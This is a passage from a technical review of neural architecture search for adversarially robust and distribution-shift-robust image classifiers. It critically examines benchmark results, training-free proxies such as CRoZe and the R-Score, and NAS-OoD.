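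Gradient masking could have distorted these figures, so Wu and colleagues checked the same five networks for the signs of it that Athalye and colleagues listed. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM on all five, and larger budgets reduced accuracy to zero. The only warning sign came from the network with four zeroize edges, where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 44.3% at 3/255, compared with 45.3% for PGD. The PGD scores of the better networks look trustworthy.

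### What a correlation of 0.985 leaves open

A high correlation over the whole space does not guarantee agreement about the best networks, which are the only ones a search cares about. Suppose two rankings agree perfectly except that the best $m$ of the $n$ networks are in random order relative to each other. The expected coefficient is then about

$$\rho \approx 1 - \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^3.$$

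Shuffling the best tenth of networks gives a coefficient of 0.999, and shuffling the best quarter gives 0.984. A coefficient of 0.985 could therefore occur even if clean accuracy gave no information about which of the best 1,600 networks is the most robust.

Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings match well among the weaker networks but less well among the stronger ones. Clean accuracies are also closer together than robust ones, so the top networks are harder to tell apart by clean accuracy. They give both findings as reasons to search for robustness directly. Whether a direct search helps depends on how much robust accuracy varies among the top networks, which correlations do not measure.

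### The search comparison

To find out, Wu and colleagues ran three simple search algorithms on the CIFAR-10 data:

- Random search draws cells at random and keeps the best.
- Regularised evolution mutates good candidates and discards the oldest member of the population instead of the worst.
- Local search starts from a random cell, tests cells that differ from it on one edge, and moves to a better one. Every cell has 6 × 4 = 24 such neighbours, so 150 lookups cover about six full neighbourhoods.

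Each algorithm could look up 150 scores per run. Some runs used clean accuracy as the score, and others used accuracy under FGSM or PGD at 8/255. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The last row shows the network with the highest average robust accuracy in the whole space.

| Algorithm | Score used in the search | Clean accuracy | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
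| Local search | FGSM | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Local search | PGD | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | Clean | 79.1% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Regularised evolution | FGSM | 79.0% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Regularised evolution | PGD | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search | Clean | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| Random search | FGSM | 77.4% | 67.4% | 47.1% |
| Random search | PGD | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
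| Most robust network | – | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |

Searching for PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 0.3 points for local search, 0.2 for regularised evolution and 0.1 for random search. On 10,000 test images, 0.3 points is 30 images. The gain for local search closed three quarters of the gap between it and the best network, but that gap was only 0.4 points.

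The effect reversed at the smaller budget. Under PGD at 3/255, all three algorithms did 0.2 to 0.5 points worse when guided by accuracy under PGD at 8/255 than when guided by clean accuracy. Local search guided by clean accuracy matched the most robust network at this budget. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that searching on robust scores finds more robust architectures therefore holds only for the larger budget.

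The comparison may also overstate the benefit of searching for robustness. Wu and colleagues describe no separate validation images, so the searches guided by PGD were probably judged on the same measurements they had optimised. Small differences between the best networks are also uncertain. *TRNAS* (2025), which proposes another search method, re-examined the dataset and found a different best network, with 79.6% clean accuracy and 48.1% under PGD. It attributes the discrepancy to small errors from the random seeds.

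### The gain compared with the spread

The choice of architecture greatly affects robust accuracy in this search space. Wu and colleagues report accuracies from about 40% to 70% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracies range from 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, to 48.2%, and a difference of 0.3 points is less than one percent of that range. A search has to avoid the bad architectures, and selecting for clean accuracy is enough to do that.

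The best networks in the space also have rather close scores. The best of 150 random draws from 6,466 networks ranks about 43rd on average, but random search guided by PGD still reached 47.1%, about one point below the best network. Switching from random search to local search gained 0.8 to 1.0 points, roughly three times the largest gain from switching the objective.

If a search already trains its candidates adversarially, adding PGD to the objective takes very little extra computation. Training with seven-step PGD for 50 passes over 50,000 images takes 50 × 50,000 × 8 = 20 million gradient computations, while a 20-step PGD test on 10,000 images takes 200,000, or one percent as many. Such a search may as well use PGD scores, or FGSM scores, which worked equally well at 8/255.

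Giving the candidates standard training and ranking them by clean accuracy would save much more computation. Each round would need an eighth of the gradients, and the correlation of 0.970 suggests that the search would still avoid most weak networks. Wu and colleagues did not test this; even their searches for clean accuracy measured it on adversarially trained networks. Both datasets are public, so the experiment would need only table lookups.

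### A search method can lose more than the objective gains

Gradient-based searches did far worse on the same data. Wu and colleagues report that DARTS, which searches for accuracy, found a cell with 33.2% clean accuracy and 21.3% under PGD at 8/255. AdvRush, its extension for robustness, reached 58.7% and 33.0%. AdvRush's lead of almost 12 points under PGD is weak evidence for a robust objective, because both searches failed, with results at least 14 points below random search. DARTS had already collapsed in this space under standard training, and AdvRush was designed for a different space.

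*TRNAS* adds more methods to the comparison. Two searches for accuracy alone, SWAP and PA&DA, reached 47.2% and 46.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Among the searches for robustness, LRNAS reached 44.3%, CRoZe 42.7%, Feng and colleagues' method 47.0% and TRNAS 48.1%, the same as the best network. SWAP therefore beat three of the four methods designed for robustness.

CRoZe's PGD figure may be a mistake. Its network scores 51.4% under FGSM at 8/255, almost the same as PA&DA's 51.3%, but scores four points lower than PA&DA under PGD. Such a gap is implausible in a dataset where FGSM and PGD rankings correlate at 0.998. A corrected figure would probably put CRoZe level with PA&DA, still below SWAP.

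### How far the result carries over

Gambella and colleagues describe NAS-RobBench-201 as a common framework for evaluating future robust searches, but it covers a narrow range of designs. Valentim and colleagues point out that extensions of NAS-Bench-201 work only for searches that use its cell and operations, which excludes their own NERO-Net.

The fixed skeleton is probably the most important restriction. All 6,466 networks have the same number of cells and the same widths, so a search cannot improve robustness by changing either. In the ARNAS experiments, changing the width of the last third of the network raised accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points, more than ten times the gain from the robust objective in this space. A robust objective might gain more in a space where the number of cells and the widths can vary.

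The networks were also trained for only fifty rounds, which may leave many of them underfitted, and underfitting lowers clean and robust accuracy together. With longer training, the best networks might differ more in conditional robust accuracy, and clean accuracy would then be a worse guide to robustness. The images are at most 32 pixels wide, and the data include no transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. The search comparison covers only CIFAR-10 and omits the dataset's AutoAttack results.

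Evidence from larger spaces is less controlled. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained networks from several searches, most of them in the DARTS space, and attacked them with AutoAttack:

| Network | Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Accuracy | 46.79% | 22.65% | 8.53% |
| PDARTS | Accuracy | 48.52% | 24.07% | 8.77% |
| RACL | Robustness | 48.59% | 22.92% | 8.99% |
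| DSRNA | Robustness | 44.87% | 25.20% | 6.47% |
| Wsr-NAS | Robustness | 43.91% | 21.57% | 8.77% |
| Feng and colleagues | Robustness | 49.97% | 29.95% | 10.38% |

RACL, DSRNA and Wsr-NAS, which search for robustness, show no consistent advantage over DARTS and PDARTS, which search for accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the first three average 23.2% and the other two average 23.4%. Feng and colleagues' network leads on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it is almost five points ahead of second-placed DSRNA and almost six ahead of PDARTS. It is about the same size as the PDARTS network, so size does not explain its lead over PDARTS.

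These results are for single networks, though, and Feng and colleagues say that researchers in this field conventionally report their best architecture. The network in the table has 85.60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but two further runs of the search averaged 82.90% and 51.98%. PDARTS has 85.37% and 51.32%, so the two further runs averaged 0.7 points more robust accuracy than PDARTS and 2.5 points less clean accuracy.

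Feng and colleagues also built Tiny-RobustBench, a dataset of 223 adversarially trained networks sampled from the larger DARTS space. Accuracy and robustness may agree less well in this space, but the evidence is weak. MGM, a score designed to predict clean accuracy without training, has a rank correlation of −0.29 with robust accuracy (by Kendall's coefficient, which also runs from −1 to 1). Other scores designed for clean accuracy have correlations from −0.14 to 0.23. However, any of these scores may also predict clean accuracy badly.

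A sample of this size cannot replace a complete table, because the best network in the DARTS space remains unknown and cells outside the sample have no scores to look up. Repeating the comparison in that space would require running many searches, half for clean accuracy and half for robust accuracy, and adversarially training the candidates from each.

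## Can robustness be predicted without training the candidates?

Most searches for robust architectures train either their candidates or a supernet. Feng and colleagues report that adversarial training in the DARTS space takes more than ten times as long as standard training. They adversarially trained a supernet in 6.3 GPU days, and searching with its weights took another 2.2.

A zero-cost proxy scores a candidate network before any training. The algorithm gives the network random weights, passes one small batch of images through it, usually computes gradients once, and reduces the result to a single score. A search using Feng and colleagues' proxy took 0.017 GPU days, or about 25 minutes, while the supernet search took 500 times as long. After adversarial training, the network found with the proxy had 52.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.79% for the network from the supernet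 search.

An untrained network's random weights contain no information about the classes it will learn, so a proxy can measure only how the architecture propagates signals and gradients. These measurements can predict robustness only if they correlate with the network's robustness after training.

### Scores based on the Jacobian

The Jacobian norm needs no trained weights, so a search can compute it on an untrained network. Another Jacobian score, called jacov, was designed to predict clean accuracy. For each of $n$ images in a batch, the algorithm computes the gradient of the summed class scores with respect to the image. It then correlates these gradients for every pair of images and finds the eigenvalues $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ of the resulting matrix. The score is

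$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\log \sigma_i + \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

with a tiny constant added to each eigenvalue to avoid division by zero. With two images and a correlation of 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is −2, the best possible value. With a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the score is −8.9. A network that responds to changes in two different images in nearly the same way will probably find it hard to learn to tell them apart.

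Robustness depends on whether a network responds similarly to an image and a slightly altered copy of it. A good network should also respond differently to different images, which is all that jacov measures.

### CRoZe

Ha, Kim and Hwang, in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, designed CRoZe to make the second comparison. The algorithm starts with a randomly initialised network and makes a copy with slightly worse weights. In each layer $m$, it moves the weights $\theta_m$ in the direction that increases the loss, by a fraction $\beta$ of their size:

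$$\theta'_m = \theta_m + \beta\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta_m} L}{\|\nabla_{\theta_m} L\|}\, \|\theta_m\|.$$

It then runs FGSM against the copy to create altered images. The original network receives the clean images, the copy receives the altered ones, and each takes one training step. Finally, the algorithm compares the two networks layer by layer. Let $z_m$ be a layer's output features, $g_m$ its gradient, $\hat\theta_m$ its weights after the training step, and let a prime mark the copy. The score is

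$$\text{CRoZe} = \sum_{m} \big(1 + \cos(z_m, z'_m)\big)\,\big(1 + \cos(\hat\theta_m, \hat\theta'_m)\big)\,\big|\cos(g_m, g'_m)\big|.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a layer's three cosines are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.5, it contributes 1.9 × 1.99 × 0.5 = 1.89, out of a maximum of 4. The first factor is higher when features are more stable. The other two are meant to show whether the network can learn clean and altered images together.

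The absolute value in the last factor is questionable. Ha and colleagues argue that perpendicular gradients make training unpredictable, but the formula gives opposite gradients the same maximum score as identical ones. When the gradients are opposite, every step that improves performance on clean images worsens it on altered ones. The sum also has one term per layer, so networks with more layers tend to score higher whether or not each layer is stable.

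Ha and colleagues computed the CRoZe score for 300 networks after one training step and again after full training. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.970, so training hardly changes how CRoZe ranks networks, but this doesn't establish that the ranking matches the networks' robustness.

### The R-Score and TRNAS

*TRNAS* (2025) uses a proxy called the R-Score, which combines feature consistency with what the paper calls linear activation capability. Many image networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of the image, and the effect of a small change to the image is proportional to the size of the change. Linear activation capability is meant to capture sensitivity to such local changes. Feature consistency is meant to capture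 stability more globally, an idea taken from Lipschitz constants.

The R-Score also distinguishes between networks that earlier proxies could not tell apart. It gave usable scores to all 223 of Feng and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. CRoZe did so for only 79.3%, and it gave the same score to some networks with clearly different robustness.

TRNAS uses an evolutionary algorithm to search a space of about $10^{20}$ networks. In each of 20 generations, 50 parents produce 50 children, giving about 1,000 new candidates in total, at 2.4 seconds each. The reported search time is 0.02 GPU days. Selecting by R-Score alone tends to favour convolutions over pooling, which makes networks larger, so the selection rule rewards compactness as well as a high score. It also groups candidates into clusters, probably to keep the survivors varied.

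The winner then receives 120 rounds of adversarial training with seven-step PGD. *TRNAS* repeated the search 20 times, far more often than is usual in this field, and compared the averages with the best published results of two other proxies:

| Search | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRNAS, average of 20 searches | 85.94% | 60.66% | 52.96% | 3.4 million |
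| Feng and colleagues, best | 85.60% | 60.20% | 52.75% | 3.4 million |
| CRoZe, best | 83.30% | 58.47% | 52.63% | 5.5 million |

Across repeated runs, the TRNAS results under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so the method finds good networks reliably. Their average is 1.6 points above the 51.32% that Feng and colleagues measured for PDARTS, which searches for accuracy alone, although the networks in the two papers were not trained in exactly the same way. The results for the repeated runs cover only FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack.

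The advantage nearly disappears under 20-step PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The TRNAS network had 18.48% accuracy, while a network from RoBoT, a training-free search that optimizes for accuracy, had 18.17% with two thirds of the parameters. Under FGSM, TRNAS led by much more, 42.54% to 23.93%.

Feng and colleagues' network also ranked lower under PGD than under FGSM on this dataset. In their own tests, it was the most accurate on clean images and under FGSM, but its 15.72% accuracy under PGD was well below that of PDARTS (22.74%) and the plain DARTS network (21.74%).

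### What the neural tangent kernel explains

CRoZe and the R-Score rest on plausible reasoning about stability. Wu and colleagues instead tried to prove which properties of an untrained network limit its clean and robust error. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how training on one image affects a network's output for another:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial W},\, \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial W} \right\rangle.$$

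Here $W$ contains all the weights and $f$ is the network's output. If $k$ is large, the outputs for the two images depend on the weights in similar ways, so a training step that raises one also raises the other. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays almost constant. The kernel of the untrained network then determines how training will go.

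Suppose two images each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and $r$ with the other. If their labels are +1 and −1, the quantity $y^\top K^{-1} y$, which measures how hard the labels $y$ are to learn, equals $2/(1-r)$. This is 2 for unrelated images and 20 for $r = 0.9$, because it is harder to train a network to give different outputs for images that are similar under its kernel.

Wu and colleagues consider training that gives the clean loss a weight of $1-\beta$ and the adversarial loss a weight of $\beta$. Let $K_{ab}$ be the matrix of kernel values between images attacked $a$ times and images attacked $b$ times, so $K_{00}$ compares clean images and $K_{01}$ compares clean images with attacked ones. The kernels for clean and robust error are

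$$K_{\text{clean}} = (1-\beta)^2 K_{00} + \beta(1-\beta)(K_{01} + K_{10}) + \beta^2 K_{11},$$

$$K_{\text{robust}} = (1-\beta)^2 K_{11} + \beta(1-\beta)(K_{12} + K_{21}) + \beta^2 K_{22}.$$

The second formula is the first with every image attacked once more. The theorem then limits the expected error of a network with $L$ layers trained on $N$ images. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

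$$\text{error} \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

with the kernel that matches the type of error. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights. Under standard training ($\beta = 0$), the limit on clean error depends on clean images and the limit on robust error on attacked ones. Under purely adversarial training ($\beta = 1$), these become attacked and twice-attacked images.

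The proof assumes a very wide two-class network with Lipschitz activation functions, trained on each image once with a suitably small step size. It also assumes that each image is a vector of length 1 and that attacks preserve this length. The architectures are single chains of fully connected or convolutional layers, and the search may vary their activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. The proof therefore does not cover the branching cells with pooling in NAS-Bench-201 and DARTS. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the constant-kernel theory cannot fully explain the success of practical networks. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, an architecture with a smaller bound need not have a smaller error.

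Wu and colleagues found that, on their own dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, scores from attacked images predicted accuracy after adversarial training notably better than scores from clean images. This fits the theorem but tests it only loosely, because a related bound improves as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue increases, and they replaced that eigenvalue with the Frobenius norm to save time. The two can move in opposite directions. In the two-image example, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0.1 but raises the norm from 1.41 to 1.90.

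Feng and colleagues build their proxy on the same theory, multiplying a kernel term by the curvature of the loss around the image. To avoid generating adversarial examples, they replace the negative of the attacked images' smallest eigenvalue with the clean images' eigenvalue. They justify this by arguing that the two eigenvalues are negatively correlated, but their proof does not establish this because it adds an unspecified term that can absorb any difference between them. The proxy also tends to favour cells without skip connections, which Feng and colleagues concede is probably a mistake because such networks are hard to train.

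Searches based on the kernel have had mixed results in the NAS-RobBench-201 data. Eigen, which uses the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, found a network with 47.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, as good as the one found by a random search that looks up 150 measured PGD scores. NASI, which uses a kernel-based limit on the training loss, reached only 37.9%.

### One proxy or fifteen

Lukasik and colleagues tested how much information 15 proxies contain about NAS-Bench-201 networks that had standard training. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse predictions. The attacks have a budget of 1/255. "Best one" means the proxy that the forest relied on most.

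| Predicted accuracy | CIFAR-10, all 15 | CIFAR-10, best one | ImageNet16-120, all 15 | ImageNet16-120, best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, jacov alone predicts clean accuracy well, but no single proxy predicts robust accuracy well. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that predicting robustness requires several proxies. On ImageNet16-120, however, jacov predicts accuracy under PGD and APGD attacks about as well as it predicts clean accuracy. The random forest may also explain some of the low values for single proxies, because it can easily memorise noise when it has only one input.

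No single proxy was essential to the combination. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important one, the $R^2$ for predicting clean and PGD accuracy together on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. Lin and Luo also argue that single metrics capture only part of an architecture and perform differently across tasks (*Per-Architecture Training-Free Metric Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, 2025).

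But the combined predictor still depends on trained networks. The forest learned from about 5,170 networks whose robustness was already known, and the surrogate in MORAS-SH also needs such examples, though fewer. In a new search space, someone would first have to train and attack enough networks to fit the predictor, and Lukasik and colleagues do not report the minimum number needed.

### Does counting parameters work as well?

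Counting a network's parameters requires no images or gradients. Ha and colleagues compared parameter count with several proxies on 500 adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, using Spearman's rank correlation. GradNorm adds up the sizes of the weight gradients, SynFlow uses only the absolute values of the weights, and NASWOT compares which ReLUs different images activate. The last column averages ten measures of clean and robust accuracy.

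| Score | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.465 |
| Number of parameters | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.401 |
| GradNorm | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| SynFlow | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| NASWOT | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.280 | 0.342 |

On average, only CRoZe predicts better than the parameter count, and only slightly. All five scores predict clean accuracy better than they predict robust accuracy. Clean accuracy after standard training is a far better predictor of robustness than any of them, with a correlation of 0.970 with PGD accuracy in Wu and colleagues' data.

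Parameter count predicts robustness well here partly because of the search space. The skeleton is fixed, so a network's size depends only on how many 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions its cell contains. The largest cell has a 3×3 convolution on all six edges. Wu and colleagues found that most of the ten most robust cells have five 3×3 convolutions and one skip connection, so choosing the largest cell comes close to the best design. But there are only 28 combinations of the two convolution counts, so many of the 6,466 cells are the same size and parameter count cannot rank them against each other.

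Size is a poorer guide to robustness in the DARTS space. Ha and colleagues adversarially trained seven networks from that space. The network chosen by SynFlow had 5.1 million parameters but only 42.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one from DrNAS, a gradient-based search for accuracy, had 4.1 million parameters and reached 52.40%.

### From a good ranking to a good choice

The CRoZe network in that comparison reached 48.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points below DrNAS and also below AdvRush (51.88%). Ha and colleagues emphasise that it had the highest average over five attacks, 55.94% against 55.80% for DrNAS. But CRoZe beat DrNAS under only one of the five, CW, by 19.13% to 6.44%, and trailed it under the other four. Both CW scores are so low that CW was probably allowed larger changes to the input than AutoAttack, so the average mixes different perturbation budgets.

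A proxy with a moderate rank correlation is unlikely to pick the best candidate. Suppose proxy scores and robust accuracies both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest robust accuracy would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the candidate with the highest proxy score would average only 1.6. Training 12 random candidates and keeping the most robust would do equally well. CRoZe's correlation with PGD accuracy is about 0.5, and Feng and colleagues' proxy has a Kendall coefficient of 0.33, which converts to about the same correlation.

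A proxy is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Under the same assumptions, adversarially training the 20 candidates with the highest proxy scores and keeping the most robust gives a result about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Training 20 random candidates would give 1.9, and reaching 2.8 would take roughly 250 random candidates. Real robust accuracies cluster near the top, so the gain in percentage points may be small.

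Ha and colleagues tried something similar in the NAS-Bench-201 space. They started an evolutionary search from cells with high CRoZe scores and sampled near the best of them. With fewer than 50 networks measured, the search found more robust cells than it did without the scores. They measured robustness with FGSM after standard training, but did not repeat the test with adversarially trained networks.

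## Can a search select for performance on out-of-distribution inputs?

A search for adversarial robustness can test candidates by running the attack they should withstand, but a search for out-of-distribution (OOD) performance usually has no such test because nobody has data from the relevant shift yet. Suppose a company has fingerprints from two phone sensors and wants a model that will also work on next year's sensor. Scoring candidates on held-out fingerprints from the same two sensors rewards a good fit to those sensors. As a substitute for testing on the new sensor, the search can generate altered images, use existing shifted test sets, or measure a property of the network that requires no shifted data. These substitutes help only if the candidates that do well on them also do well on the real shift.

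### A generator that makes validation harder

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, create the stand-in during the search. They use a supernet like the one in DARTS and add a second network, the generator $G$, which redraws training images in the style of an invented domain $\tilde{k}$. The search solves

$$\min_\alpha \max_G\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x, \tilde{k})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha, x).$$

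For each batch of images, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. The generator makes an altered copy of every image.
2. The supernet's weights $w$ take a step that lowers the loss on the original images.
3. The generator takes a step that raises the supernet's loss on the altered copies.
4. The architecture weights $\alpha$ take a step that lowers the loss on those copies.

Without limits, the generator could succeed by turning every image into noise, which would be useless for comparing architectures. Two extra losses discourage this. One penalises the generator if it cannot turn the altered copy back into the original. The other penalises it if a separate classifier, pretrained on the known domains, no longer recognises the object. The resulting images have different backgrounds, textures and colours. But the second loss also discourages any shift that would make that classifier fail,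 and a real shift may well do so.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of shift. NICO shows animals and vehicles in different contexts, such as on grass, on snow or in water. PACS shows seven classes of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each test leaves one style out of training. The third dataset contains fingerprints from three phone sensors. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

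| Dataset | ResNet-18, plain training | ResNet-18, best method for OOD training | NAS-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 75.19% | 82.67% | 85.16% |
| PACS | 79.05% | 82.80% | 84.23% |
| Fingerprints | 93.05% | 95.83% | 98.77% |

The searched networks have 2.3 to 3.4 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18. On fingerprints, the error rate fell by 70%, from 4.17% to 1.23%. (For PACS, the paper also gives a slightly lower average of 83.89%.)

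### How much of the gain comes from the generator?

The table compares a searched architecture with a hand-designed one, so it does not isolate the effect of the generated images. Comparisons with other searches on NICO are more informative. Random architectures averaged 78.68%, DARTS reached 79.61%, and two other searches that use ordinary validation images, SNAS and ISTA-NAS, reached 83.00% and 83.63%. ISTA-NAS thus scored 8.4 points above plain ResNet-18 without generated images, and NAS-OoD scored 1.5 points above ISTA-NAS. Without the requirement that the generator can restore the original image, NAS-OoD reached 83.86%, only 0.2 points above ISTA-NAS.

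The training methods in the table may also be weak baselines. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Bai, 2022) describes a comparison of fourteen algorithms on seven datasets in which plain training beat most methods designed for unseen domains when all received the same tuning. One such method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises a model if its classifier is not optimal in every training domain. On the NICO dataset, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.19% to 60.58%.

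Adding the invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty to DARTS, SNAS and ISTA-NAS lowered their accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that a search reduces the ordinary loss but not the penalty, and so needs generated data instead. But IRM lowered accuracy more for ResNet-18, which involved no search, so the penalty itself may be poorly suited to these data.

Pretraining matters much more than any of these choices. When Bai and colleagues trained all the networks on PACS from scratch instead of starting from ImageNet weights, NAS-OoD's accuracy dropped from 84.23% to 53.80%.

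Few searches have followed this approach. In their 2026 survey, Gambella and colleagues list NAS-OoD as the only search for generalisation to unseen domains. *G-NAS* (2024) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which an object detector must generalise from a single training domain. It searches for an architecture for the detector's prediction head and adds a penalty that discourages the network from relying only on the features that are easiest to learn.

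For networks that classify graphs, *Causal-aware Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts* (2024) builds on an earlier idea of choosing an architecture for each input graph. This lets the architecture adapt to an unfamiliar graph, but the rule for choosing it comes from the training graphs, so it can also fail under a distribution shift.

### When the search has a sample of the target

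The problem is easier if the search can use some data from the new distribution. In domain adaptation, a model trains on labelled data from one domain and typically has unlabelled data from another. *Network Architecture Search for Domain Adaptation* (Li and Peng, 2020) adds maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of features are, to a gradient-based search. The search therefore favours architectures that represent both domains similarly.

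AdaptNAS also draws on domain adaptation. Li's 2025 thesis, *Vision Neural Architecture Designs for Improved Robustness and Accuracy*, describes it as a search for both ordinary accuracy and OOD robustness that uses adversarial learning to narrow the gap between them. *α DARTS Once More* (2022) reports 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet for one version, AdaptNAS-S, which is no better than the 74.9% for PC-DARTS, a method that searched for accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone.

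An ImageNet score like this measures how well an architecture performs on a second dataset after training on it, not how a trained model handles inputs unlike its training data. The same limitation applies to the transfer result in *RevoNAD* (2025), a search guided by a language model that includes confidence as an objective. Giving confidence more weight improved the CIFAR-10 accuracy of architectures found on ImageNet16-120 by up to 2.71 points, but the two datasets have different classes, so the networks still had to be trained on CIFAR-10.

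Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026), in *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample from the target distribution. In their training data, 40% of the labels are wrong, and the largest class has up to 100 times as many images as the smallest. A small second network gives each training image a weight. An image can have a high loss because its label is wrong, in which case it should get less weight, or because its class is rare, in which case it should get more. Sugawara and colleagues therefore give the second network features of the image and its label instead of the loss, and search for the network's size and the layer that supplies the features.

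In one of the harder settings on CIFAR-10, using a fixed weighting network with one layer of 100 nodes gave 59.9% accuracy on clean, balanced test images. Using the largest network in the search space gave 65.3%, and the search gave 67.3%, so most of the gain came from a bigger weighting network. The search also needs extra target data. It used 500 clean, balanced images to train the weighting network and another 500 to compare candidates.

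### Three thousand vision transformers

Ho and colleagues evaluated 3,000 vision transformers to find out how much architecture matters under distribution shift. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called an embedding, and combines information across patches over many layers. Ho and colleagues drew 1,000 architectures from each of three existing supernets, called Tiny, Small and Base, and tested them with the supernets' weights, without further training.

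The eight test sets are all variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions as CIFAR-10-C, and ImageNet-P applies milder changes. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and Stylized ImageNet contains images redrawn in other styles. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. ImageNet-D contains generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar objects and tests OOD detection.

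| Supernet | Range of ordinary accuracy | Average range under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Small | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Base | 0.6 points | 2.7 points |

A range is the gap between the best and worst of the 1,000 networks. The largest on any single shift was 11.85 points, and on ImageNet-C the gaps widened as the corruptions became more severe. Ho and colleagues point out that a leading training method for OOD generalisation gained only 1.9 points, but that gain is measured against a reasonable baseline, while the ranges are measured against the worst network in the sample. Replacing a typical network with the best one would gain roughly half the range, or about 1.4 to 2.4 points.

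Chance also widens the ranges. ImageNet-D has 4,800 images, and one of the Small networks classifies about 14% of them correctly. If 1,000 networks all had this true accuracy and their sampling errors were independent, the best and worst measured accuracies would differ by about three points. Testing all the networks on the same images reduces this effect. The observed ranges on ImageNet-D are 8 to 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

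Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under shift fairly well only on the mild ImageNet-P. When Ho and colleagues divided the Small networks into 30 groups by size, the network with the highest ordinary accuracy in each group was generally not the best under shift. By contrast, ordinary accuracy almost determined the robustness ranking of the adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, but that space includes some very bad networks. The ordinary accuracies of the 1,000 Base networks are all within 0.56 points, or 280 of the 50,000 validation images, and can hardly be used to rank networks that are so similar.

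### Proxies under shift

Ho and colleagues also tested whether training-free proxies can find the networks that do well under distribution shift. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, averaged over the three supernets and, in the third column, also over all eight test sets. DSS and AutoProx-A were designed for vision transformers, CRoZe and the Jacobian for adversarial robustness, and the other three proxies for the ordinary accuracy of convolutional networks.

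| Score | Ordinary accuracy | Average under shift | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| Operations per image | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| DSS | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| AutoProx-A | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CRoZe | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| SNIP | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| GraSP | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
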